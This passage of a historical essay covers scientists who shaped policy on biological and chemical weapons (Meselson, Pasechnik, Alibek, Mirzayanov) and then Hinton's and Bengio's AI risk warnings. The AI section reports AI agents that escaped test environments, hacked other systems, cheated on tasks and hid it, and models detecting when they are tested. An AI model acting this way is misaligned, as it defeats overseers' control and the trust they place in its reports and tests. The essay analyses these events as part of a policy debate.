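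Without Meselson, there would still have been a review, a critical report from the science advisers and a defence secretary ready to give up the weapons. The chance that Nixon would renounce them by the end of 1970 might have been 75 per cent without Meselson and 85 per cent with him. The higher figure allows for influence that is now difficult to trace. Swyter's letter suggests that some of the Pentagon's scepticism originally came from Meselson. Ivan Bennett, who chaired the science advisers' panel, also appeared with Meselson and Swyter at the meeting published as Meselson, Bunn and colleagues (1970), in *Symposium on Chemical and Biological Warfare*, but only after his panel had finished its work.

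### Toxins and tear gas

Meselson probably had more effect on a smaller decision three months later. Nixon's announcement had not mentioned toxins, the poisons that living things produce. Bacteria make botulinum toxin, for example, but the toxin is not alive and cannot spread from person to person. The Army could keep toxins if they counted as chemicals, and both Guhin and DuBridge thought they did.

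In January 1970 Meselson sent Kissinger a paper, "What Policy for Toxins?", arguing that the definition should not settle the matter. The Army already had nerve gas, which works quickly and passes through the skin, so enemy soldiers have to wear clumsy protective suits. Against toxins they would need only a mask. A toxin attack over a wide area would therefore kill unprotected civilians without hindering soldiers much. But a cheap toxin that covered a large area could tempt countries without nuclear weapons, and secret work on toxins at Fort Detrick would make other governments doubt that the Americans had given up germ weapons.

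Meselson added a section on the president's credibility, quoting a Washington Post editorial that said Nixon could "scarcely have renounced typhoid only to embrace botulism". Guhin included the line in a summary for Kissinger before a meeting with Meselson that February.

Laird's department wanted to keep the option of making toxins chemically, which the United States could not yet do. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted the option of making them by either method, and the State Department wanted no toxins at all. By Meselson's account, Kissinger recommended the compromise that Laird favoured, but Nixon chose to give up toxins altogether. Kissinger later told Meselson that only the section on credibility had mattered to the president.

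This account is second-hand, and Meselson was recalling it after more than fifty years. But his paper reached the White House before the decision, and Nixon chose what it recommended over his defence secretary's advice. The State Department had also recommended it, and anybody could have read the editorial. Meselson may have raised the chance of a complete ban from 45 to 65 per cent.

The decision left the Army with no biological weapons work, so it planned to hand its Fort Detrick laboratories and the production plant at Pine Bluff, Arkansas, to the health department, and to halve its spending on biological research to about $10 million a year. In 1975 a Senate committee found that the CIA had kept a small store of toxins and germs despite the decision, including 100 grams of anthrax.

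Meselson's access did not help him on tear gas. He urged Kissinger not to exclude it from the Geneva Protocol, but American forces in Vietnam were using about 100 tons of it a month. In July 1970 Kissinger still advised Nixon to tell the Senate that the treaty allowed tear gas and herbicides. Niels Bohr had likewise failed to persuade leaders who were counting on the atomic bomb. Meselson succeeded on biological weapons, which the president could easily do without. His advice was to "go to the top", but he doubted that others could copy his method and was not sure he could have done it himself without knowing Kissinger.

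### A treaty without inspectors

Britain had proposed a treaty against biological weapons in the summer of 1969, and Nixon endorsed its aims in his November announcement. The Soviet Union at first wanted to ban chemical and biological weapons together, which would have delayed any agreement because neither superpower was ready to give up its nerve gas. In 1971 the Soviet government accepted a separate treaty, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972.

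Countries that join the Convention promise not to develop, produce or stockpile germs or toxins except in types and quantities that they can justify for peaceful or protective purposes. It does not specify those quantities and provides no inspectors. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can veto action. Inspection would have been difficult because a tank that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon. Nixon had less reason to insist on inspection because he had already given up the weapons without asking for anything in return. The Soviet Union signed the Convention but secretly enlarged its own programme.

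Nixon's renunciation might have raised the chance of a convention by the end of 1972 from 20 to 70 per cent. If Meselson made the renunciation ten percentage points more likely, he raised the chance of a convention through that decision by a tenth of those 50 points, or five points. This is much less than the usual story of the biologist who persuaded a president suggests, but still a lot for one person to contribute to a treaty.

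Negotiators later tried to add inspections, and Meselson joined the American delegation for one of their meetings. The United States rejected the result in July 2001. The George W. Bush administration doubted that inspectors could detect cheating, and feared that they would expose business secrets and interfere with defence research. Meselson believed that the drug industry's trade association had opposed inspections without asking the companies. After the United States had pulled out, Roy Vagelos, the head of the drug company Merck, told him over lunch that he would welcome inspections, because the valuable secrets were in the research laboratories, not the factories.

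Meselson still thought a treaty without inspectors was worth having. A former Soviet negotiator had explained to him that it might work because, when a government committee meets to consider a secret weapons programme, somebody from the foreign ministry can ask what will happen if the other side finds out.

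## Defectors with secret knowledge of the Soviet biological weapons programme

Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a secret laboratory in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989. When Soviet Foreign Ministry officials proposed in January 1990 to tell the West slightly more about biological weapons, he was already describing the Soviet programme to British intelligence. The atomic scientists and the molecular biologists had argued mostly from science that other experts could check, whereas Pasechnik knew things that outsiders could hardly learn any other way.

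### What Biopreparat hid

The Soviet government set up Biopreparat in 1973, the year after it signed the Biological Weapons Convention. Officially it was a civilian organisation that developed medicines and vaccines, and it did do some civilian work. The arms control researchers Leitenberg and Zilinskas wrote the fullest history of the programme, using interviews with former Soviet weapons scientists, Communist Party papers, and declassified British and American documents. They found that Biopreparat's real task was to apply genetic engineering to germ weapons. Strategic Studies Quarterly's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a review of their book, puts the whole programme's staff at 65,000. The armed forces had their own laboratories, where they kept the finished weapons.

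Most of the staff could not have revealed much. As cover, Biopreparat told the neighbours that its work was civilian and told many of its own employees that it was defensive. At one institute, only about 30 of the 4,200 staff were cleared to know that the work was offensive, though others must have guessed.

Western governments had been suspicious of the programme since 1979, when anthrax killed dozens of people in Sverdlovsk, a city with a military germ laboratory. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Matthew Meselson found this plausible at the time, but after the Soviet collapse he led a team to the city and showed that the spores had come from the laboratory. British intelligence had been more suspicious. Christopher Davis, a defence intelligence officer, recalled in Frontline's *Dr. Christopher Davis* that in the 1980s his colleagues had "quite a lot of the bones" of the programme but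 little detail about weapons.

### Pasechnik's evidence

Pasechnik was 38 when the government offered him his own institute in 1975. He said that nobody told him directly what it was for, and that he worked it out from top-secret documents. In his first interview, which Urban (1993) published in The Spectator as *The Cold War's Deadliest Secret*, he said that he defected out of "disgust" with the work and a wish to "help stop the programme". On a business trip to France, he went to the British embassy in Paris and asked for asylum.

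He also said he did not learn that the work broke a treaty until after he left. That is believable, since Pravda had reported that the Convention was in force without printing the article that banned the weapons. But he had run the institute for years after learning its purpose, and he gave this account more than three years after he left. He said many of his colleagues were cynical and saw no reason to give up a well-paid job.

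Pasechnik showed that the programme was ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated, according to the Federation of American Scientists. He also changed analysts' view of its purpose. They had been debating whether any Soviet germ weapons were meant for the battlefield or for attacks on whole populations. Davis remembered his heart sinking as he read the first message about Pasechnik, because it pointed to attacks on whole populations.

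The British microbiologist David Kelly took part in all the inspections that followed. In *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002), he wrote that the two governments already had an "impressive catalogue" of intelligence by the mid-1980s, but that only Pasechnik's evidence was credible enough to get the attention of senior policymakers.

Pasechnik told Urban that when he left, his programme had not yet succeeded in making a plague strain that would resist antibiotics. None of the weapons the Soviet military had stockpiled contained genetically engineered germs.

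### A quiet protest

President Bush did not mention the Soviet biological weapons programme when he met Mikhail Gorbachev at Malta in December 1989. The American and British governments did not want to embarrass Gorbachev in public, because he was withdrawing from Eastern Europe and losing power at home.

Officials in Moscow had realised what Pasechnik could tell the British. In *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, Hoffman (2010) published the internal papers, which a Communist Party official had kept. On 5 January, the Foreign Ministry proposed only to tell the West that the Sverdlovsk outbreak was under investigation and to offer to exchange some information. Five days later the defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected that an exchange would contradict everything the Soviet Union had said about never having had such weapons. The next day the deputy foreign minister,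 Viktor Karpov, withdrew the passage as "unfortunate ambiguous wording". The ministry had backed down within a week, which contradicts the former Soviet negotiator's description of it to Meselson as a restraining influence.

On 14 May 1990 the British and American ambassadors delivered a joint protest in Moscow. The next day Lev Zaikov, who oversaw the arms industry, sent Gorbachev an account of the programme that left out a good deal. Two days later the American secretary of state, James Baker, gave the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, a paper on what the Americans knew. Shevardnadze said he didn't think it could be true. On 1 August he told Baker, "We have no biological weapons," from a script that officials had drafted in Zaikov's office. He later hinted at the episode in his memoirs and added that "lying is always unproductive".

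Bush and Margaret Thatcher also raised the matter with Gorbachev in person, and he invited their experts to visit. The two sides then spent months negotiating the terms, which gave the institutes time to clean up and rehearse their explanations.

Davis was on the team that made the visits in January 1991. In one dark steel test chamber, his hosts told him that the light was broken. When a colleague passed him a torch, a Soviet official seized his hand and would not let go. The inner door was badly dented, as if by explosions, but the hosts said that workmen had used a hammer to make it fit. The inspectors left more suspicious than when they arrived, but without proof that the Soviet officials would accept.

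### Alibek changes his mind

Kanatjan Alibekov, an army colonel and Biopreparat's first deputy director, was one of the officials who had to deceive the visitors. He had also brought the Foreign Ministry the draft Soviet reply to the May 1990 protest. By his account, Karpov told him he knew none of the reply was true.

Alibekov, who later called himself Ken Alibek, believed that the Americans were hiding a programme of their own. American agencies had encouraged that belief until 1971 by feeding Soviet intelligence false reports that the United States was still secretly making germ weapons, although no known Kremlin document shows that the reports influenced Soviet decisions.

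In December 1991 Alibek joined a Soviet delegation that inspected four American sites. In Frontline's *Dr. Kanatjan Alibekov*, he said that he saw abandoned buildings and knew Soviet intelligence had no other sites to suggest. The American programme he thought he was competing with had ended 22 years earlier. A general had warned his own subordinates on the delegation that they would lose their jobs if they found no evidence of an American programme. Alibek reported that no such programme existed. He left the army in January 1992 and Biopreparat in February, and that autumn he fled with his family to the United States.

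Alibek's reason for the work no longer held, as Rotblat's had not, and he had also lost trust in his superiors. The Soviet Union dissolved in the same month as his American trip, which must have made it easier to leave. But he gave up a good deal, and wrote in his 1999 memoir, *Biohazard*, that he would have been a major general by then if he had stayed.

He had a better overview of Biopreparat than Pasechnik did, and Kelly found his information of "considerable value". As one of the people responsible, he could also confirm that the hosts had lied to the inspectors in 1991.

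### Yeltsin's admission and the Trilateral Statement

Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, admitted in April 1992 that the programme had existed and banned it. By August another defector had told the British and American governments that parts of it were continuing. Their foreign ministers wrote to the Russian foreign minister that this was happening "without [Yeltsin's] knowledge". Urban asked a deputy foreign minister about Biopreparat's denials, who replied, "So what can we do?"

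The three governments signed a joint statement in Moscow that September. In it, Russia said it had ended offensive research, halved the staff of its military biological programmes and cut their research funding by 30 per cent. It agreed to let British and American experts visit any non-military biological site at any time. Visits to military sites would come later, on a reciprocal basis. The State Department announced that there would be "unrestricted access" to the military sites, including taking samples and interviewing staff. The Federation of American Scientists reproduces both the statement and the announcement.

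Hansard (1994) records a British minister telling Parliament that experts had visited five non-military sites in Russia since the agreement. Nobody from either country ever inspected a military site.

The main obstacle was reciprocity. Britain and the United States wanted to investigate a suspected violator, but Russia insisted on mutual visits, which let it make accusations of its own. The visits came in rounds of four sites, and when inspectors asked to see a suspect plant next door to the one they were visiting, the Russians counted it as another visit. Russia then wanted agreement on detailed rules before anyone entered a military site, as well as access to American military laboratories overseas. In April 1996 the Russian foreign minister wrote to his American counterpart about the process but got no answer, and the process ended.

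In February 1994, as part of the return visits, Russian inspectors went to two sites owned by the drug company Pfizer, including a derelict factory that the US government had equipped to make anthrax during the Second World War. Pfizer was so worried about its trade secrets that Vice President Al Gore had to persuade it to let the inspectors in. Kelly thought the reaction of Pfizer, and later of the industry's trade association, was one reason the United States rejected inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention in 2001. Pfizer's own objection partly contradicts Meselson's belief that the association had acted without consulting its members. Kelly's account also means that Pasechnik's defection, which exposed the cheating, may have inadvertently made an inspection system slightly less likely.

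### How much Pasechnik changed

The inspectors chose the four institutes for the first visits because Pasechnik knew them well, which is nearly conclusive evidence that he influenced the visits. The Carter and Reagan administrations had protested several times about the anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk, and each time the Soviets had blamed tainted meat. Pasechnik's defection raised the chance that foreign inspectors would enter a Biopreparat institute by the end of January 1991 from perhaps 2 per cent to perhaps 50 per cent.

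Pasechnik had less effect on the weapons themselves. The Soviet leadership was already discussing the destruction of its stocks in 1986, because it expected a chemical weapons treaty to bring inspectors into its factories. Alibek dated the first pressure to about the same time, though he thought the dismantling really began with the British and American pressure that followed Pasechnik's defection. By then the leadership was probably already moving to get rid of the stocks, but not to end the research. Much of the research later shrank because the state that paid for it had collapsed. Kelly noticed that the institute at Obolensk had turned to civilian work for economic reasons rather than because of arms control.

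Yeltsin had his own reasons to confess. He had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the leak, he wanted Western help, and he could blame the Soviet Union. But he was also answering questions that Britain and the United States could not have asked so precisely without Pasechnik's information. His defection may have raised the chance that Russia would admit to the programme by the end of 1992 from 35 to 65 per cent.

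Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reported that, despite the earlier admission, official Russian policy was once again to deny that the Soviet Union had made biological weapons. Many of the officers who ran the programme kept their posts or were promoted. Zilinskas and Mauger (2018) still treated it as an open question whether Russia was developing biological weapons.

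### Alibek's warnings and his credibility

Alibek can't be credited with changing Russian policy, because he reached the United States after Yeltsin's admission and the Trilateral Statement. He influenced American policy instead. He first told his story to officials in secret and then, from 1998, to journalists and Congress.

That year President Clinton announced a $420 million plan to stockpile vaccines and antibiotics, according to Columbia University's *The demon in the freezer?*. A Japanese cult had released nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995, so the government was worried about terrorism before Alibek went public. Wright (2006) argues in *Terrorists and biological weapons* that the Clinton administration came to see germ terrorism as a huge threat despite informed dissent.

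Much more money followed after letters containing anthrax killed five people in the autumn of 2001. The FBI later concluded that an American scientist at Fort Detrick had sent them. Alibek testified to a House committee on 12 October, a week after the first death. By the end of 2008 the government would have spent $50 billion on defence against biological terrorism, according to Miller-McCune's *Bioterror in Context*, an interview with the immunologist William Clark. Clark thought natural epidemics were a far greater danger. The letters would have led to this spending even without Alibek. He probably had more effect on what officials feared than on the budget, since he could describe from experience how a state had made such weapons in bulk.

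By then he also had a financial interest. The record of the U.S. House of Representatives (2001) lists him as president of Advanced Biosystems, a biodefence company. In 2007 David Willman reported in the Los Angeles Times that, by Alibek's own count, he had won about $28 million in federal grants and contracts for himself or his employers. He had lent his name to pills that supposedly strengthened the immune system. He had also warned about Iraqi biological weapons before the 2003 invasion, and nobody found any.

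Some of his claims about the Soviet programme also came into doubt. He wrote that in 1988 the Soviet Union was preparing to put germs on its largest long-range missiles. He had not mentioned this in his debriefings, and American intelligence does not believe that the weapon existed. Soviet engineers had begun work on such a weapon in the 1970s but never finished it. The subtitle of *Biohazard* calls him the man who ran the programme, but he was the deputy head of its civilian half.

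Davis, who had debriefed Pasechnik and had nothing to sell, also described missiles carrying germs as a Soviet achievement, so Alibek did not simply invent them. Alibek was already urging the government to develop medical defences in his Frontline interview, and he insisted that they could work. He may have gone into business because he believed this. The contracts do not show that he was lying, but they gave him a reason not to tone down his warnings.

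He was most reliable about what he had done and seen up to 1992, much of which Pasechnik, the inspectors and later historians could confirm. He had no comparable access to Iraq or to terrorist groups, so on those subjects he was one expert among many. Audiences still gave his views on them extra weight because he had run a germ factory.

### Mirzayanov goes public at home

The chemist Vil Mirzayanov spent thirty years working for the Soviet military. As the Soviet Union broke up, he joined the democratic movement, and his institute in Moscow fired him for it. In September 1992, he and another chemist, Lev Fyodorov, revealed in the newspaper Moscow News that the institute had secretly developed a nerve agent more powerful than any previously known.

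Less than two weeks earlier, negotiators had agreed on the text of a treaty banning chemical weapons. Mirzayanov believed the weapons makers wanted to keep the new agent secret so they would not have to destroy it. Asked why he had risked prison, he said, "It occurred to me that I was engaged in a criminal enterprise." In *Russia's Secret Nerve Gas*, Moynihan (1994) put an article containing this remark into the US Senate record.

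The security police arrested him that October and held him for about eleven days. Chemical weapons were not on the list of state secrets until the prime minister added them in March 1993, five months after the arrest. Prosecutors used that order against him, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Russian Whistle-Blower Calls Closed Trial ‘a Crime’* (1994). When his closed trial began in January 1994, he refused to attend and went back to prison. American diplomats protested repeatedly, and in March the chief prosecutor dropped the charges. A Moscow court later awarded him 30 million roubles (about $15,500), according to The Moscow Times' *Landmark Court Case Won by Mirzayanov*, but another court overturned the award.

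Russian officials at first refused to confirm or deny what he had written. They told the Los Angeles Times (1992) that such research wouldn't break any promise anyway, because nobody had signed the treaty yet. But the government charged him with revealing state secrets, which made his story much more believable than its denials.

Pasechnik gave his evidence to two governments that could take it to Gorbachev, and he was safe in England while they did. Mirzayanov made his evidence public, and Western governments put more visible effort into freeing him from prison than into investigating the weapon. When countries began signing the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, its lists of chemicals did not include the new agents. Arab News' *The scientist who leaked Russia’s Novichok ‘conspiracy’* reports Mirzayanov's explanation that Russia had kept them secret.

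In 2018 attackers used one of these agents, known as Novichok, to poison the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in the English city of Salisbury. The treaty's members added the agents to its lists the following year. That decision owed much more to the poisoning than to a newspaper article from 1992. But when the British prime minister named the poison eight days after the attack, the public could already read about its origins, thanks partly to Mirzayanov.

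## Hinton and Bengio as founders who warn

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio added authority to the case that AI could be catastrophic, which others had been making for years, mostly without reaching governments. Listeners had reason to believe them because they had helped to invent the technology and were now speaking against their own life's work. They had no secrets to reveal about AI, unlike Pasechnik and Mirzayanov, who had facts that hardly anyone outside their laboratories knew.

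### Arguing against one's own interest

In 1966 the psychologists Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams tested whether people trust a speaker more when he argues against his own interest. Participants read an interview about how tough the courts should be, with the speaker described as either a criminal or a respected public official. The criminal persuaded nobody when he argued for more lenient courts, which would have suited him. When he argued for stronger law enforcement, he was about as persuasive as the official. Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human. Chapter 8* cites the experiment as evidence that people trust speakers who have nothing to gain.

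Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken studied the reasons in 1978. Their participants read about a small town whose main company was polluting a river. The company could change its waste disposal at once and risk financial trouble, or change it gradually and risk ruining the river for good. A lawyer running for mayor gave a speech in favour of the environment. The researchers varied whether his background was in industry or environmental causes, and whether he spoke to company workers or to environmentalists and tourism businessmen.

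*Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (Wood, 1978) reports that when the lawyer had an environmental background, participants thought he was sincere but had a distorted view of the facts, which the researchers called a knowledge bias. When he was speaking to environmentalists, participants suspected him of saying what the audience wanted to hear, a reporting bias. Either suspicion made him less persuasive. He was more persuasive when he said the opposite of what participants expected, because they inferred that he had little choice given the facts.

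By leaving Google, Hinton removed one obvious source of reporting bias, since he no longer had an employer to please. By warning about AI, he and Bengio also went against the knowledge bias people would expect of them, because those who have spent decades on a technology usually think well of it. But neither gave up as much as Coxon later did, since Hinton was ready to retire and Bengio kept his university post.

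Petty, Fleming and colleagues (2002) write that research has consistently found that people trust speakers more when they defy expectations. Wood was more cautious and noted that some experiments had not found this effect. She also predicted that it would fail when a claim was very far from what listeners already believed, because they would suspect the speaker of bias rather than accept the claim. Her prediction may apply to warnings of human extinction, because they make such an extreme claim.

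### Who persuades people about AI

The heads of AI companies have given similar warnings, with less success. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups that tested messages about AI on conservatives and liberals. The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August the firm replaced the warnings with the story of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked other systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. Participants found the story much more persuasive, and many were horrified. The firm had also changed other parts of the script, so the comparison is rough.

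An audience can easily attribute an executive's warning to self-interest, because calling a product dangerous also makes it sound powerful. In Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026), former technology executive Steve Dowling called such warnings "part fundraising" and part ego. Another consultant told Axios that the executives might simply be honest. In Eagly's experiment, however, participants discounted a speaker they thought was sincere but biased.

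Hinton and Bengio are harder to dismiss in this way. However, ScienceBlog's *Americans Trust AI Scientists Less Than Climate Experts* reports that in surveys from 2023 to 2025, Americans trusted AI scientists less than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they feared unintended consequences. If that distrust leads people to expect AI researchers to play down the danger, a researcher who warns of it may gain credibility, as the criminal did.

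The two men also chose to warn of extinction, a message that is hard to rally support for. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test on 1,063 people in which threats to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. Extinction did worst in every demographic group. People may still change their minds if they hear the case at length. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people at a Harvard book talk, and those who knew least about the subject shifted most. But people who choose to attend such a talk are probably more open to persuasion than most.

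### From a resignation to a summit

Hinton's departure from Google made news around the world on 1 May 2023, and newspapers called him the "godfather of AI". Four weeks later the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton was listed as the first signer and Bengio as the second, followed by the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

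The organisers wanted to show that many experts took the danger seriously, and they made agreement easy by not proposing a rule. Bengio had already signed a more demanding letter in March, in which the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit, asked laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for six months, but no leading laboratory did so.

In June the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced an international summit on AI safety, which met at Bletchley Park in November. By then, according to *Big bang, low bar*, the extinction question had come up in the White House, in Downing Street and in the European Parliament. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quoted the entire statement to the Parliament in September. Sunak quoted it in a speech a week before the summit.

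The matching words prove that the statement reached both leaders, but not that it changed what either of them did. Both credited AI experts as a group, without naming Hinton. His influence cannot explain some of the British effort, because the government had announced £100 million for an AI taskforce in April 2023, a week before he spoke out.

At Bletchley, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration acknowledging that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. François-Philippe Champagne, Canada's innovation minister, said that "everyone acknowledged" the potential risk to human existence, and that he was considering a safety organisation like those Britain and the United States were creating. Canada set one up the following year. Such institutes have tested new models, but mostly with the companies' consent, and the declaration was not binding. *How could the United Nations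 Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee called the apocalyptic fears exaggerated, though the committee did not rule out a catastrophe.

Hinton and Bengio had less success with a binding rule. In 2024 both supported a California bill that would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophic harm. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Nine days later Hinton won a share of the Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks.

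### Bengio's report and the call for a ban

The Bletchley governments also wanted a shared report on the scientific evidence, and Bengio became its chair. The first full International AI Safety Report appeared in January 2025. Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* describes the second, to which about 100 experts contributed. That 220-page report covers dangers from deepfakes to new biological weapons, and warns that safety tests are becoming less reliable because models increasingly detect when they are being tested.

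The report makes no specific policy recommendations. That probably makes it easier for governments with different policies to accept the same evidence, but it also means Bengio cannot use the report to ask for a law, so he does that separately. Speaking to Transformer as a researcher and not as chair, he said an international agreement was in countries' own interest, because each wants the others to follow rules.

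Bengio also tried to reduce the danger directly by launching LawZero in June 2025 with about $30 million from philanthropists. It is developing an AI system that would have no goals of its own. The system would estimate whether another AI system's action is likely to cause harm, and could block it if so. This could help without any new law, but only if companies chose to use it.

In October 2025 Hinton and Bengio signed another Future of Life Institute statement, this one calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that such AI could be built safely and the public strongly supported building it. The signers included Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind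 did not sign, though all three had signed the 2023 sentence on extinction risk. Unlike that sentence, the ban would have limited their own companies. No government has adopted the ban.

By September 2026, several AI agents had broken out of their test environments. *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* opens with these incidents. Bengio acknowledged that many people suspected the companies' warnings were a marketing stunt, but said independent experts had confirmed the behaviour. He also rejected the companies' claim that competition prevented them from slowing down: "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can."

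Bengio asked for licences like those for medicines, aircraft and nuclear power. Developers would have to convince independent experts that a system was safe before training it, and again before releasing it. They would also have to report every security incident and carry liability insurance. Because insurers pay for accidents, they would have a reason to charge reckless developers more, but they would struggle to price a catastrophe that has never happened and could bankrupt them.

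The Security Council gave him an audience at the highest level, but the subject was already on the agenda, so his speech cannot be what put it there. He said he was encouraged that the UN Secretary-General and many national leaders had called for control of frontier AI that same week.

### Disagreement from equals

Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio but disagreed with them, which makes their standing a poor guide to who is right. He argued that language models don't understand the physical world and can't plan, so making them larger would not produce human-level intelligence. He also thought that the desire to dominate comes from human evolution, not from intelligence itself, and that engineers could therefore build very capable machines with safe goals.

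Hinton replies that a machine may seek power without wanting it for its own sake. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more control and without being switched off, so a capable system may seek both even if its goal is harmless. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. The 2026 incidents support part of the argument. According to Bengio, agents escaped containment to cheat on tasks people had given them, then hid the cheating. They had no evident wish to rule anyone, but their designers had not managed to give them safe goals.

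LeCun worked for Meta when he made most of these arguments, so listeners could suspect him of bias. It is harder to suspect Richard Sutton, a Canadian pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which machines learn by trial and error. Bengio asked him to sign the letter calling for a pause, and he refused. "I look for it, and I do not see an argument," he told Brownell (2023), in *Doom, Inc*, a report for the Canadian news site The Logic. He found the imagined disasters implausible and said he was extremely disappointed in Hinton and Bengio. Yet Andrew Barto, with whom Sutton wrote the field's standard textbook, signed the extinction statement.

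### Present harms and future ones

Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher who had lost her job at Google in 2020, and others objected that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and invasion of privacy. After Hinton left Google, some former colleagues were angry that he had not spoken up for its ethics researchers or for employees who protested its military contracts. Hinton told CNN that the ethics researchers' concerns were less "existentially serious" than his own, which did not answer the complaint that he had stayed silent while others took the risk of speaking out.

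Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the distraction claim in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news items about AI's threat to humanity, its current harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. Reading about existential threats made people see AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It did not consistently reduce their concern about present harms, which stayed higher than their concern about existential threats.

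One result pointed the other way. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The effect had borderline statistical significance after the researchers corrected for the number of tests, and it did not recur in the third experiment, which had 4,800 participants.

This is good evidence that readers can worry about both, but weaker evidence about governments, because ministers have limited time and a summit on one danger may displace a meeting on another. Money can also change priorities. Kyunghyun Cho, an AI researcher at New York University, told Brownell that generous grants for work on catastrophic risk had probably influenced what junior academics chose to study.

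*Big bang, low bar* answers a *Nature* editorial that had told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. It argues that the worse a possible disaster would be, the lower its probability must be before anyone can safely ignore it. This justifies some attention to extinction, even from people who think it improbable, but it does not settle how much attention, if any, should shift away from present harms.

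### The charge of a funded campaign

Brownell found that the 2023 warnings were part of a coordinated, well-funded effort. The Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute had both received money from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, which also paid the salaries of technology fellows in the US Senate. Sutton called the open letters a deliberate attempt to change which opinions sounded respectable.

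The organisers used the two men's names to recruit signatories. The Future of Life Institute's president sent Ramón Brena, a retired AI researcher in Mexico, an e-mail with the subject line "Invitation to join Hinton, Bengio & Amodei", asking him to sign the extinction statement. Brena had signed the pause letter because he was worried about lost jobs and companies taking people's data. He declined this time because he thought the extinction claim had little basis in science and the comparison with pandemics was manipulative.

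Bengio replied that he belonged to neither the Future of Life Institute nor Open Philanthropy, and that he did not consider himself part of effective altruism, the movement associated with Open Philanthropy. The Future of Life Institute said it had received nothing from Open Philanthropy since 2020. Bengio's independence is less clear now, because both organisations were among the first donors to his nonprofit, LawZero.

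The money helps explain when the statement appeared and why so many people signed it, but not why Hinton and Bengio changed their minds, since they had done so before the statement existed. Neither needed a grant-maker to become famous or find work. But a long list of signatures is weaker evidence than it looks if the same organisers recruited many of the signers, partly by telling them who else had signed.

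### Builders as forecasters

Knowing how to build a system is different from knowing what it will do to the world. A commenter in the forum discussion *Is there an equally high level of expert consensus* points out that AI researchers work on the next technical problem and do not specialise in predicting how fast the whole field will move or what will follow. In 2016, for example, Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, but hospitals still need radiologists.

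Many AI researchers have not studied the arguments about catastrophe closely. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, reports that only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence. Yet 78 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The respondents fell into two camps, which saw AI as either a controllable tool or an uncontrollable agent.

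Hinton and Bengio are therefore most credible when they describe how these systems learn, what they already do and how little anyone can guarantee about their behaviour. Their estimates of when AI will surpass people, or how likely it is to kill them, deserve less weight, as Alibek's views on terrorists did. But no other profession has a proven method for predicting an unprecedented event either, so weak forecasts are no reason to assume the danger is small.

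### ChatGPT as the rival cause

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, five months before Hinton left Google. Millions of people could then see for themselves what AI could do, and politicians did not need a scientist to tell them it mattered. *New surveys find that most Americans support AI regulation* describes Rethink Priorities' April 2023 poll of 2,444 American adults. About 70 per cent wanted AI regulated, and 51 per cent supported a pause on some kinds of development, while 25 per cent opposed one. Hinton had not yet spoken out. Bengio had signed the pause letter, but few of those polled are likely to have known his name.

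Sunak also had other sources of advice and other motives. He met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in May 2023, and he wanted Britain to lead in AI. The European Union had proposed its AI law in 2021, and legislators gave so much attention to general-purpose models in the final version because of ChatGPT's success.

Even so, ChatGPT did not determine which danger governments would discuss. They could have held a summit about jobs, copyright or false information. A warning about extinction from company heads alone would have looked like advertising, and philosophers had warned of it for years without prompting a summit. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, who runs a Canadian campaign group on AI safety, told Brownell that the scientists' letters had played a huge role in changing the conversation. He was not neutral, but he had been worried about AI since 2015 and could compare the conversation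 before and after the letters.

Without ChatGPT, the chance of an international summit on the catastrophic dangers of AI by the end of 2023 might have been 3 per cent. With ChatGPT but without Hinton's and Bengio's warnings, it might have been 30 per cent, and with both, 45 per cent. On these guesses, ChatGPT was the larger cause, adding 27 percentage points to the two men's 15. ChatGPT also contributed to their 15 points, because its release changed Bengio's mind and made audiences ready to listen.

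Their effect on binding rules has been much smaller. Newsom vetoed the bill they supported, and no country has banned superintelligence. When Bengio addressed the Security Council in 2026, his strongest evidence was what the companies' AI agents had done that year.

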